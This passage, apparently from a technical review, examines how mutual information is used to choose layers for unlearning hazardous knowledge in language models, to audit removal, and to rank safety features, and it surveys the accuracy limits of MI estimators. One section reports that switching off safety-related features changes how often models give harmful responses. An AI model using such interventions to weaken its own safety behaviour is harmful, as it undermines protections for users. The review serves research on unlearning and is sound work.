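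An ablation study, which removes parts of a method one at a time, could have isolated the selection step. Hu and colleagues ran one on Yi, with these results:

| Variant | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 27.5 | 60.3 |
| RMU's loss in place of the contrastive loss | 50.7 | 61.4 |
| No gradient projection | 27.4 | 58.4 |
| Random target vectors | 27.6 | 57.6 |

Every variant keeps the MI step. The unedited model scored 51.0% on the same questions, so with RMU's loss the edit removed almost nothing, even at the layer selected using MI. RMU with its own tuned settings did better on Yi, which suggests the swapped-in loss needed different settings. Either way, nearly all the removal in this experiment came from how the method edits.

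The missing comparison is between FALCON's edit at its chosen layer and the same edit at other layers, including the one with the highest MI. This would be quick to run on a small model. For a Llama 3.2 model with 16 layers and TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, estimating MI on the full sample took 260 seconds. In a separate timing test on TOFU, a complete FALCON edit took about 14 seconds. If the two timings are comparable, editing each of the 16 layers would take less than four minutes, slightly less than the MI estimate. Evaluating the 16 edited models would take more time, and estimating MI on a tenth of the sample took only 67 seconds and led to the same choice of layer. Still, the case for using MI to avoid a slow search looks weak at this scale.

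For the same Llama model, Hu and colleagues state that layer 3, which they selected using MI, also gave the best unlearning performance. Their tables report the MI values and timings but no unlearning scores for the other layers, so readers can't tell how much better layer 3 was. In a later discussion, they describe MI as an auxiliary tool and say they typically select one to three layers. They also accept that most layers could contribute to unlearning. If most layers work, good unlearning at layer 3 is weak evidence that MI identified the right layer.

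The most direct evidence for the MI step comes from Mistral, where Hu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients at the layers with the lowest and highest MI. It stayed near zero at low MI, so the two objectives hardly interfered, but varied widely at high MI and was often negative. We would expect this if a low score marks a layer where edits do less collateral damage.

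But in all three models, low MI values occurred mostly in the earlier layers, and entanglement was greater in deeper ones. Comparing the lowest-MI layer with the highest-MI layer therefore also compares an early layer with a late one, and depth alone might explain the result. A fairer test would compare layers at similar depths with different MI, or check whether MI predicts gradient conflict across all layers after controlling for depth. An editor who cares about gradient conflict could also measure it directly instead of estimating MI.

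### What the score measures without a pairing

Hu and colleagues describe sampling from both datasets but don't say how to pair the forget-set vectors with the retain-set vectors. The true mutual information between independently drawn texts is zero at every layer, so the meaning of the score depends on how an implementation pairs the vectors.

The simplest program would pair the vectors by row, matching the first hazardous text with the first Wikipedia article. Such pairs are arbitrary, so the true MI is zero unless the two files share an order, such as shortest text first. The estimates could still differ systematically between layers. The joint entropy covers the dimensions of both sets at once, so Scott's rule gives it wider bumps than the separate entropies, and the errors don't cancel in the MI estimate. The size of these errors depends on how many components PCA keeps and on the shape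 of the data, both of which can vary with depth. Finding the same layer at every sample size doesn't rule this out, because a systematic error can be just as stable as a real effect.

A program might instead record one vector per token and pair the vectors by position, matching the tenth token of one text with the tenth token of another. The true MI could then be above zero, because activations carry information about position. The score would reflect how strongly each layer encodes token position, which is unrelated to biology.

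The third option is to pool the two sets and use the entropy of the pooled set, $H(M)$, in place of the joint entropy. The result is no longer MI, but it has a connection to overlap. For sets of equal size,

$$H(F) + H(R) - H(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(F) + H(R)\big] - \mathrm{JSD}(F,R)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. Less overlap raises it and so lowers the score, as FALCON's reasoning requires.

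The first term on the right measures how spread out the activations are, not how much they overlap. If PCA has kept 50 components, doubling every activation raises this term by 50 × 0.693, or about 35 nats, while the JSD can never exceed 0.693 nats. A pooled score would therefore mostly rank layers by spread unless someone rescaled the activations first. Activations tend to spread out with depth, as the closest pair of prompts did in Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, so early layers could score lowest for that reason alone.

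Randomly reordering the retain-set vectors would show whether the published scores measure dependence. If the score at each layer stays the same, the pairing has no effect on it, and the score must come from the shape of the two sets taken separately.

### A useful score need not be mutual information

The best defence of FALCON is that its score can be a good guide to which layers to edit, even if it shouldn't be called mutual information. An editor needs a number that predicts where an edit will work well, and the Mistral gradient result suggests that FALCON's score might do this. Li and colleagues had also arrived at layer 7 through their own experiments before anyone computed an MI score, so two different procedures led to the same layer.

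This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it changes the claim that needs testing. If the score is only a heuristic, the theory of mutual information no longer supports it, and it should be trusted only if it predicts results better than simpler rules do. One such rule is to edit about a quarter of the way up the network, which would have picked roughly layer 7 in the 32-layer models and layer 3 in the 16-layer Llama. There is no good reason to prefer the more complicated MI score until someone finds a model where it disagrees with the simple rule and picks the better layer.

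To measure overlap, an editor could instead use the MI between an activation and a label for the set its text came from. This needs no pairing because each text has exactly one label. Researchers already use this quantity, but mainly to judge edits after making them.

### Measuring what an edit has left behind

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) audit image classifiers by measuring the mutual information (MI) between features and forget-set membership. Goel and colleagues audit language models by splitting a similar quantity into parts. Upadhyaya and Sikdar use each feature's MI with a response label to choose which features to switch off or amplify.

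| Work | Quantity | Estimator | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | MI between forget-set and retain-set activations | Kernel density, after PCA | Choosing a layer to edit |
| Jeon and colleagues | MI between a layer's features and forget-set membership | Neural | Auditing removal |
| Goel and colleagues | Information about forget-set membership shared by the models before and after the edit | Two logistic-regression probes | Auditing removal |
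| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | MI between one feature and whether the response is harmful | Nearest neighbours | Ranking features to intervene on |

Jeon and colleagues first showed how easily an edit can produce misleading results on tests that check only a model's outputs. They took a network trained to sort images into ten classes and spent 6.2 seconds retraining only its last layer so that it never gave one class as its answer. On a standard test for traces of the forgotten data, the result came closer to a properly retrained network than any of five published unlearning methods did. But the earlier layers were unchanged, so all the internal features of the forgotten class survived.

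Their remedy, the Information Difference Index (IDI), estimates the MI between each layer's features and a label for whether the image belongs to the forget set. The estimator is neural. For each layer, they freeze the network up to that point, replace the rest with fresh random weights and train it to match features to labels. The better it does, the higher the estimate. They then compare the edited network with the original and with one retrained without the forget set:

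$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{\text{edited}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y)\right]}$$

If the estimates add up to 2.0 for the original network, 1.5 for the retrained one and 1.9 for the edited one, the IDI is (1.9 − 1.5)/(2.0 − 1.5) = 0.8, so the edit removed only a fifth of the difference between the original and retrained networks. An IDI of 0 means the edited network's total equals the retrained network's, and 1 means it equals the original's.

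On the ten-class task, the network with only its last layer changed scored 1.000, as it should. The network edited with SALUN, a method that uses gradients to decide which weights to change, scored 0.936, although it got 99.99% of the images it was meant to forget wrong. The network edited with COLA, the method Jeon and colleagues propose, scored 0.010.

A separate test supports these numbers by showing that the edited networks' features still held the information needed to recover the forgotten class. Jeon and colleagues gave each network a new last layer and trained only that layer on 2% of the data. Networks edited with SALUN and two other methods then recognized over 82% of the forgotten class's test images, while the retrained network recognized at most 41%.

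The IDI measures usable information more than true MI. A network with random weights scored −1.281, far below the retrained one. A random network may well preserve most of the information in an image, but in a form that is hard to extract with the newly trained layers.

Subtracting the retrained network's values gives the IDI a control that FALCON's score lacks. If photographs of ships are easy to tell from photographs of horses however a network was trained, that affects both networks' values, and the subtraction removes it. The layer-by-layer differences also come closer to a localization claim than anything in FALCON. The original and retrained networks hardly differed in the early layers, so Jeon and colleagues compute the index from the last few blocks. But a difference at a late layer shows where the forgotten class became easier to recognize, and weights in earlier layers may have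 contributed to it. Jeon and colleagues use the index to judge a finished edit, not to choose where to make one.

Applying the index to hazardous knowledge would require a language model trained without that knowledge. Retraining a large model for each audit is too expensive, though the models trained on filtered text in *Deep Ignorance* are close to what an auditor would need. Jeon and colleagues also allow another unlearned model as the reference, but a score of zero then means only that the edit did as well as the one used to produce the reference model.

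### Splitting the information into removed and remaining

Goel and colleagues compare a language model's representations of the same text before and after an edit. Let $B$ be the representation in the base model, $U$ the one in the unlearned model, and $Y$ whether the text belongs to the forget set. Their method, partial information decomposition, separates the information that both representations provide about $Y$ from what only one provides:

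$$I(Y;B) = \text{unique}_B + \text{shared}, \qquad I(Y;U) = \text{unique}_U + \text{shared}$$

They call the part unique to the base model "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge". If the base model's representation gives 0.9 bits of information about membership, the unlearned model's gives 0.6, and all 0.6 are shared, then the edit removed 0.3 bits and left 0.6. Another term covers information available only from the two representations together.

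Goel and colleagues estimate the shared part by training two logistic-regression probes, one on each model's final hidden layer. Both probes are trained to predict membership, with a penalty when their predictions differ. The estimate is the entropy of the membership label minus the probes' average prediction loss. It is a lower bound, so stronger probes might find more shared information.

They tested this on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles and text related to Harry Potter. Models with more residual knowledge tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data. That correlation is the best reason to take the measure seriously, since it connects the score to something an attacker could do.

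The terms "residual knowledge" and "unlearned knowledge," however, overstate what these quantities measure. If $B$ and $U$ both determine the text, as full states do, the exact residual knowledge equals the entire entropy of the label and the exact unlearned knowledge is zero, however well the edit worked. Goel and colleagues regard a high residual score as an undeniable sign of incomplete unlearning, but their definition compares the edited model only with the original. A simple probe might recognize a Harry Potter passage by its vocabulary even in a model that had never trained on the books.

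Their mathematical argument for moving from probes to MI also needs correcting. The form of Fano's inequality they cite gives a minimum error rate of zero or less when the label has two values, so it rules nothing out. A tighter form supports their point. If half the texts belong to the forget set and a probe misclassifies 10% of all the texts, the MI is at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The decomposition covers only the final hidden layer, so a developer can use it to detect that an edit was incomplete but not to find where to edit next.

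### Ranking features by mutual information

Upadhyaya and Sikdar use MI at a finer scale, to select single features at each layer. Their estimation problem is far easier than FALCON's. Each calculation involves one number and a yes-or-no label, so they don't need to model a density in dozens of dimensions, and each feature value is paired with the label of the response to the same prompt. They use Ross's 2014 estimator, which is based on how the labels mix among nearby values of the feature.

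MI doesn't distinguish a feature that accompanies harmful responses from one that accompanies refusals, so Upadhyaya and Sikdar made the score positive if the feature's average value was higher before harmful responses and negative if it was lower. They computed the scores on prompts from TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 questions about potentially harmful uses of technology, and kept 1,500 for testing interventions. Other language models judged by majority vote whether each response was harmful.

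For English prompts, the strongest features for harmful responses peaked at layer 19 of 32 in Llama, layer 21 of 28 in Qwen and layer 40 of 42 in Gemma. The features for harmless responses peaked at layers 23, 25 and 38.

They then tested whether the features affect the model's responses by setting them to zero or raising them while the model wrote the first tokens. Switching off safety features changed how often the model gave harmful responses, so the features influence this behaviour as well as correlating with it. It could also disturb the language of the response, and in one case the output switched to another language. A feature that has high MI with harmfulness may therefore also serve other purposes.

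This comes closer to localization than FALCON's layer choice does, because an intervention supports the statistics. It locates a point that influences whether the model complies. The intervention edits activations during a response, so it doesn't change the weights or whatever they store about dangerous technology.

The two approaches also lead to edits at opposite ends of the network. Hu and colleagues look for the lowest MI and edit an early layer, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar look for the highest and find it mostly in late layers. They studied different models, but the results don't conflict because the scores measure different things. One compares two collections of text, and the other relates a feature to a model's response. A developer using mutual information to choose a layer could therefore end up at either end, depending on the score.

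## How accurate mutual information estimators are

Every MI score researchers have used to choose a layer or audit an edit is an estimate from a finite sample. The second premise of the case for MI-guided editing is that these estimates are accurate enough to rank layers. Their accuracy depends mostly on how large the true MI is and how many dimensions the dependence involves.

### From counting to critics

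Counting works for the two-by-two table of prompts in the earlier example but fails quickly in higher dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if the finest details of a distribution are a tenth as wide as its range in every coordinate, an estimator needs many more than 10<sup>K</sup> samples, where K is the total number of coordinates in both variables. Two vectors of five coordinates each would need far more than 10 billion samples. Older methods, including those that infer density from the distances between neighbouring samples, often fail beyond about ten dimensions in total.

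Small samples also bias MI estimates upward. If topic and activation were independent in the example of 100 prompts, the true MI would be zero. But the four cells would seldom hold exactly 25 prompts each, and any departure from 25 produces a positive estimate.

Neural MI estimators are designed to avoid modelling the whole distribution. They train a network, called the critic, to score both real pairs, such as two measurements of the same text, and shuffled pairs, in which each $x$ is paired with a $y$ from a different sample. If the variables are independent, the critic can't tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The easier they are to tell apart, the higher the MI.

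### The Donsker–Varadhan bound and MINE

For any critic $T$, the Donsker–Varadhan bound states that

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(X,Y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(X,Y)}\right]$$

The first term rewards high scores for real pairs, and the second penalizes high scores for shuffled ones. The two sides are equal when $T$ is the logarithm of the density ratio $p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))$. This ratio is how many times as often a pair occurs among real pairs as among shuffled pairs.

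In the table of prompts, a cell with 40 prompts has a ratio of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, so the best critic scores it ln 1.6 = 0.470. It scores a cell with 10 prompts ln 0.4 = −0.916. Real pairs fall in the fuller cells 80% of the time, so the first term of the bound is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. Shuffled pairs fall in them half the time, so the average of $e^T$ is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, and its logarithm is zero. The bound is therefore 0.193 nats, which equals the 0.278 bits found by counting. A cruder critic that scores the fuller cells 1 and the others 0 gives a bound of only 0.180 nats.

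Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive this bound and its relatives from a common starting point:

1. Guess the distribution of $x$ given $y$, and call the guess $q(x|y)$. The average of $\ln[q(x|y)/p(x)]$ over real pairs is at most the MI, and the shortfall is the average divergence between the guess and the truth.
2. Build the guess from a critic by setting $q(x|y) = p(x)\,e^{T(x,y)}/Z(y)$, where $Z(y)$ is the average of $e^{T(x,y)}$ over all $x$. The unknown $p(x)$ then cancels, leaving the average of $T$ over real pairs minus the average of $\ln Z(y)$.
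3. Replace the average of $\ln Z(y)$ with the logarithm of the average. This can only increase the quantity subtracted, so the result is still a lower bound. It is the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

Belghazi and colleagues turned the bound into an estimator in 2018, called the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE). It uses a neural network as the critic and trains it to make the bound as high as possible.

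MINE's estimate can be too low or too high. A critic that is too weak, or that stops training too early, misses part of the dependence and gives a low estimate. A critic that trains for too long on a small sample can memorize which pairs are real, and the estimate then rises above the truth. Even with a fixed critic, the second term adds bias because it is the logarithm of a sample average. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (Wunder, Groß and colleagues, 2021) explains that this logarithm is too low on average, so subtracting it biases the estimate upward. Poole and colleagues therefore conclude that MINE computes neither an upper nor a lower bound on MI, although it is derived from a lower bound.

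### The NWJ bound

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan's bound, NWJ, avoids the logarithm of a sample average. It uses the fact that $\ln z \le z/e$ for any positive $z$:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(X,Y)] - \frac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(X,Y)}\right]$$

Both terms are now plain averages. With a fixed critic and fresh samples, the estimate on average equals that critic's lower bound, so its average does not exceed the true MI.

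The drawback of the NWJ bound is that its critic has more to learn. The bound is exact only when $T$ equals one plus the logarithm of the density ratio, whereas adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Donsker–Varadhan bound. The crude critic that gave 0.180 nats in the example above gives only 0.116 with NWJ. Both bounds also average $e^T$ over shuffled pairs, and a few very high scores can dominate that average.

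### InfoNCE

InfoNCE turns estimation into a multiple-choice test. From a batch of $K$ real pairs, it takes each $x_i$ and asks the critic to pick out its own partner $y_i$ from the $K$ candidates in the batch:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{T(x_i,y_j)}}$$

The fraction is $K$ times the probability that the critic assigns to the right partner. If the critic cannot distinguish the right partner from the others, that probability is $1/K$ and the estimate is zero. If the critic always assigns the right partner a probability of 1, the estimate reaches its maximum, $\ln K$.

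With a batch of 64, InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed 4.16 nats, or 6 bits. Variables that share 5 nats and variables that share 50 would both get estimates of 4.16 or less. Raising the limit to 10 nats takes a batch of about 22,000, and the critic would have to score about 485 million combinations per batch. InfoNCE is popular because its estimates vary little from batch to batch, but this doesn't show that they are accurate near the limit.

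### Difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, propose an estimator that doesn't use a critic. It starts from

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

where $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty left in $X$ once $Y$ is known. They train one model to predict $X$ alone and another to predict $X$ from $Y$, and subtract the second model's average surprise from the first's.

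A model's average surprise on new data can't be lower than the true entropy, so both entropy estimates tend to be too high, but their difference can be too high or too low. If the true entropies are 100 and 90 nats and the models' estimates are 103 and 92, the MI estimate is 11 nats when the true MI is 10. If the second model were worse and its estimate were 96, the MI estimate would be 7 nats.

McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, for which a formula gives the true MI. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on fresh batches of 128 pairs. The values are in nats:

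| True MI | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stopped at its ceiling, ln 128 = 4.85. The difference of entropies did far better, but the comparison favours it because its models were Gaussian, like the data. Still, a version of it with logistic distributions did about as well. For every method, the researchers chose the settings that brought the final estimate closest to the true value, which is impossible when that value is unknown.

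They then applied the method to text, using a language model for the first term and a translation model for the second. The estimates were 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English–German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs, where the true MI is zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of that size is small compared with 120 bits, but it is more than twice the maximum possible MI with a yes/no label, which is 1 bit.

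Later versions use normalizing flows, invertible networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (Ni and Lotz, 2025) fits both densities together and reports a better balance of bias and variance on standard tests.

### What no estimator can guarantee

One might hope that a cleverer bound would make large MI measurable. McAllester and Stratos proved that it can't, at least for anyone who wants a guarantee without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method takes $N$ samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is below the true MI at least 99% of the time. Then, for any distribution and $N \ge 50$, the number is at most

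$$2 \ln N + 5$$

with probability at least 96%. With 1,000 samples the limit is 18.8 nats, and with a million it is 32.6. Multiplying the sample by a thousand adds less than 14 nats to what the method can certify.

The proof depends on outcomes too rare to appear in the sample. It is easiest to follow for the divergence between two distributions, $p$ and $q$. MI is such a divergence, where $p$ is the distribution of real pairs and $q$ that of shuffled pairs. Suppose we give an estimator all of $p$ but only $N$ samples from $q$.

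1. Construct a decoy that draws from $q$ with probability $1 - 1/N$ and from $p$ with probability $1/N$.
2. The decoy gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of the probability that $p$ gives it. The ratio of the two never exceeds $N$, so the divergence from $p$ to the decoy is at most $\ln N$.
3. With probability $(1-1/N)^N$, about 37% for large $N$, a sample of $N$ outcomes from the decoy contains no draws from $p$. It is then indistinguishable from a sample from $q$.
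4. An estimator that regularly reported more than $\ln N$ for samples from $q$ would therefore often report more than $\ln N$ for samples from the decoy, where that is false. A lower bound that holds 99% of the time can't do this.

McAllester and Stratos make a similar argument for MI, using entropy. If a distribution has a long tail of rare outcomes, a sample of $N$ will probably not contain any of them twice. The sample then looks like one from a distribution with only a fixed multiple of $N^2$ outcomes, whose entropy is at most $2 \ln N$ plus a constant. The MI of discrete variables can't exceed their entropy, and the result extends to continuous variables because sorting them into fine enough bins recovers their MI.

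This result contradicted a theorem in the MINE paper, which stated that a modest number of samples was enough for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to a mistake in the proof. Belghazi and colleagues had used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average by the range of the quantity averaged. They used the range of the critic's scores, $T$, but the quantity averaged is $e^T$. The range of $e^T$ grows exponentially with the range of the scores, and so does the number of samples needed. If scores run from 0 to 10, for example, $e^T$ runs from 1 to about 22,000.

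The limit applies to guarantees, so an estimate can exceed it and still be right. The difference-of-entropies estimator came within 2% of the true value of 106 nats using 384,000 pairs in total, for which the limit is about 31 nats. It did so by assuming a family of distributions that suited the data. Nobody knows whether such an assumption holds for a language model's activations.

### Scatter that grows exponentially

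A separate result shows that a perfect critic doesn't solve the problem. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, suppose that the critic already knows the exact density ratio and only has to average it over $n$ shuffled pairs. The variance of the NWJ estimate is then at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

where $I$ is the true MI in nats. For MINE the same bound holds in the limit of large $n$. The proof is short. Over shuffled pairs, the variance of the ratio equals its average over real pairs minus one, and the average of a ratio is at least $e$ to the power of its average logarithm, which is the MI.

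| True MI (nats) | Smallest standard deviation with 1,000 shuffled pairs (nats) | Shuffled pairs needed to bring it down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.2 million |

An invented example shows where the scatter comes from. Let $X$ take one of 22,026 equally likely values, and let $Y$ always equal $X$, which makes the MI 10 nats. The density ratio is 22,026 when the two values match and zero when they don't. Among 1,000 shuffled pairs, there is a 96% chance that none match, in which case the average ratio is 0 and NWJ gives 11 nats. If exactly one pair matches, the average ratio is 22 and NWJ gives −11 nats. Over many repetitions the estimates average to the correct 10 nats, but no single run gives 10.

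In the formula, $n$ is the number of independent shuffled pairs. 1,000 samples can be recombined into almost a million shuffled pairs, which aren't independent but can still reduce the scatter considerably. The scatter still grows exponentially with $I$. Wunder and colleagues extend the result to imperfect critics, for which the variance grows exponentially with the estimated MI.

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, reduces variance by clipping scores. When it averages $e^T$ over shuffled pairs, it replaces any score above a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$, and any score below $-\tau$ with $-\tau$. In their Gaussian tests, this made the variance almost 100 times smaller than NWJ's, with similar bias. But clipping lowers the rare high scores that the exact average depends on, so it can add bias.

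### Consistency tests on images

Where nobody knows the true MI, a researcher can still check whether estimates obey the rules that MI must obey. Song and Ermon did this with two sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They took $X$ to be an image and $Y$ its top few rows, and ran three tests:

- **Independence.** With no rows showing, the MI should be zero, and it should not fall as more rows appear. The critic-based methods passed. A method that models the densities separately did not.
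- **Data processing.** Adding a second copy of the same image with fewer rows showing gives no new information, so the estimate should stay the same. InfoNCE and SMILE did well on both sets of images. MINE did poorly on MNIST, and the density-modelling method did poorly on CIFAR-10.
- **Additivity.** Two unrelated images with their top rows should give twice the MI of one. Every critic-based method failed unless very few rows were showing. With many rows, the estimate for two images was about the same as for one, while the density-modelling method almost exactly doubled it.

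No method passed all three tests. The additivity failure matters most for comparing activations, because an estimator that has levelled off can give the same estimate for two pairs of variables even when one pair shares twice as much information as the other. An estimator could also pass every test and still be wrong by a constant factor.

### Labels and pairs of activations

These limits all concern large MI, so they affect some of the scores used in unlearning much more than others. A yes/no label has at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so its MI with any other variable cannot exceed that. This is well below InfoNCE's ceiling for a batch of 64 and far below McAllester and Stratos's limit. At 0.69 nats, the standard deviation in Song and Ermon's formula can be as low as 0.03 nats with 1,000 shuffled pairs.

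A label also allows a simpler method, which is to subtract a classifier's average cross-entropy loss on new texts from the label's entropy. Goel and colleagues use this kind of estimate. The result is a lower bound on the MI, apart from sampling error in the measured loss, which McAllester and Stratos's analysis limits. If the classifier never gives either answer a probability below 1%, then with 10,000 new texts the measured average is within 0.06 nats of the true average 95% of the time. With 1,000 texts, the margin is 0.20 nats.

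The result measures usable information, but a researcher who treats it as an estimate of MI at least knows which way it errs.

Label estimates that avoid the limits for large MI can still be too high, because fitting many coordinates to a small sample inflates the estimate. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) studies the MI between the activity of many neurons and a discrete stimulus, using an estimate of how often each neuron fires for each stimulus. The bias scales as S(N + 1)/(2T), where S is the number of stimuli, N is the number of neurons and T is the number of samples. For two labels, 4,096 coordinates recorded only as high or low, and 10,000 texts, the formula gives about 0.41 nats, more than half of the largest possible MI. Testing the classifier on texts it did not train on prevents this kind of inflation.

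The MI between two activation vectors has no such ceiling. If an editor pairs texts by subject, the two vectors can share any information that the texts share. That shared information could be around 120 bits, or 83 nats, before any compression if related biology texts resemble related news articles. Song and Ermon's formula implies that a critic would then need about 10³⁶ shuffled pairs to bring the standard deviation down to 1 nat. Shortening the vectors, as Hu and colleagues do with PCA, would reduce the MI, but nobody can tell by how much without estimating the MI itself.

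Neither theorem directly limits the kernel density estimator in FALCON. Song and Ermon's result applies to estimators that use critics, and McAllester and Stratos's applies to methods that guarantee a lower bound, which kernel density estimation doesn't. A FALCON score could therefore be any size, but the true MI isn't guaranteed to be at least that large.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

For years, researchers tested estimators mainly on Gaussian data, because a formula gives its true MI. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee (2024) built image and text datasets whose true MI is also known. They toss a fair coin to choose a class, then draw two different examples of that class, such as two positive film reviews. The examples share only their class, so their MI is exactly 1 bit. Joining ten independent pairs end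 to end gives 10 bits. To get values in between, they switch the second example's class at random, and switching it 11% of the time halves the MI.

For text, they used sentence embeddings from BERT, which are the nearest thing in these benchmarks to a language model's activations. The table gives the square root of each mean squared error they report, in bits, so it combines bias and scatter:

| Data | True MI (bits) | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | SMILE (τ = 5) |
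|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Images | 2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Images | 10 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Text | 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Text | 10 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

When the true mutual information is 2 bits, the choice of estimator hardly matters, and the typical error is about a fifth of the true value. At 10 bits, the best estimator depends on the data. SMILE has the smallest error of the four estimators on text but more than twice NWJ's error on images, so a good result on Gaussian data doesn't show which estimator to use on activations. Critics with more layers were no more accurate.

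When the true MI was 1 bit, enlarging the images from 100 to 10,000 pixels hardly changed the estimates, and most methods stayed within 2% of the true value. Long vectors alone therefore don't make the estimates inaccurate. As the number of independent shared bits grew, estimates became unreliable at about 64 bits for text, compared with about 4 for Gaussian data.

The benchmark is easier than real activations, though. Lee and Rhee fine-tuned BERT on the classes so that a simple classifier could read them from the embeddings without error. When they placed unrelated photographs behind digits, the true MI stayed the same, but the estimates became much less accurate once the photographs reached about 40% of full strength. Activations for research papers also contain a lot of unrelated information, including style, format and length.

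They also estimated MI at successive layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The estimates were accurate at the upper layers but too low at the lower ones, so they rose with depth, which is impossible for the true values under the data-processing inequality.

In a newer benchmark, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) also found that no method is best everywhere. They compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics and generative methods, which model the distributions themselves. In low dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods did better than the critics and used less computing power. This supports the approach of Upadhyaya and Sikdar, who use a nearest-neighbour method on one feature at a time. But the two nearest-neighbour methods in the benchmark did worst when one variable was discrete, so a yes/no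 label needs a version designed for discrete variables, like the one Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose.

More data soon stopped helping the critics. For single-number variables with a true MI between 0 and 10 nats, InfoNCE's average error fell from about 3 nats with 100 samples to 1.1 with 2,000, and was still about 1.1 with 10,000. The critics were accurate with as few as 500 samples when the MI was low, but could not measure high MI with any sample size tested. The generative methods were better at measuring high MI but needed the most data, and tended to overestimate when they had too little. Distorting the data with an invertible network, which doesn't affect the true MI, made every method much less accurate.

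### What recent estimators achieve

The best recent results assume that the dependence between two vectors involves only a few underlying dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues show that mutual information can then be estimated even when the vectors are long. For example, if two 500-number vectors are related only through ten hidden quantities, the sample has to cover those ten dimensions rather than all 500.

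Their procedure adds several safeguards to an ordinary critic:

1. Train the critic on part of the data and follow its estimate on the rest. Stop at the point where the estimate on the held-out part peaks, and report the estimate on the training part at that point. Later estimates reflect memorization.
2. Let the critic compress each vector to a few numbers, and raise that number until the estimate stops rising.
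3. Repeat the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If it changes in a straight line as the subsets shrink, extend the line to an infinite sample. If the line curves, report that the estimate has failed.

The test used 500-dimensional vectors made by passing ten related pairs of hidden numbers through random networks, with a true mutual information of 4 bits. It also included other recent methods on the same data. LMI compresses each vector separately before estimating mutual information. GAN-DIME trains a critic with a different objective and reads the density ratio directly from it. MINDE uses diffusion models, which also power many image generators.

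| Method | Estimate from 256 pairs (bits) | Estimate from 16,384 pairs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with the procedure | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.05 |
| LMI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE (two versions) | Failed | 131 and 412 |

Getting close to 4 bits from 256 pairs of 500-dimensional vectors is a real advance. With the larger sample, however, the estimate is 3.7 ± 0.1, which is three error bars from the true value of 4. The error bars include scatter and the uncertainty of the fitted line, but not a bias that is the same in every subset. MINDE's absurd values are probably due to too little data, since Foresti and colleagues found that it was the best of their methods at handling high MI when it had enough.

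The procedure's success depends on the number of hidden dimensions. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden dimensions, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 pairs. With 500, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits because each dimension carried only 0.008 bits, too little to detect. In a simplified linear model, they found that the number of samples needed to detect any dependence grows as the square of the number of hidden dimensions divided by the MI.

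Accuracy also depends on the size of the MI. When the true MI was 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped at its 7-bit ceiling and SMILE greatly overestimated the MI. SMILE was accurate only in a version that adds noise to the compressed vectors and penalizes unnecessary detail in them.

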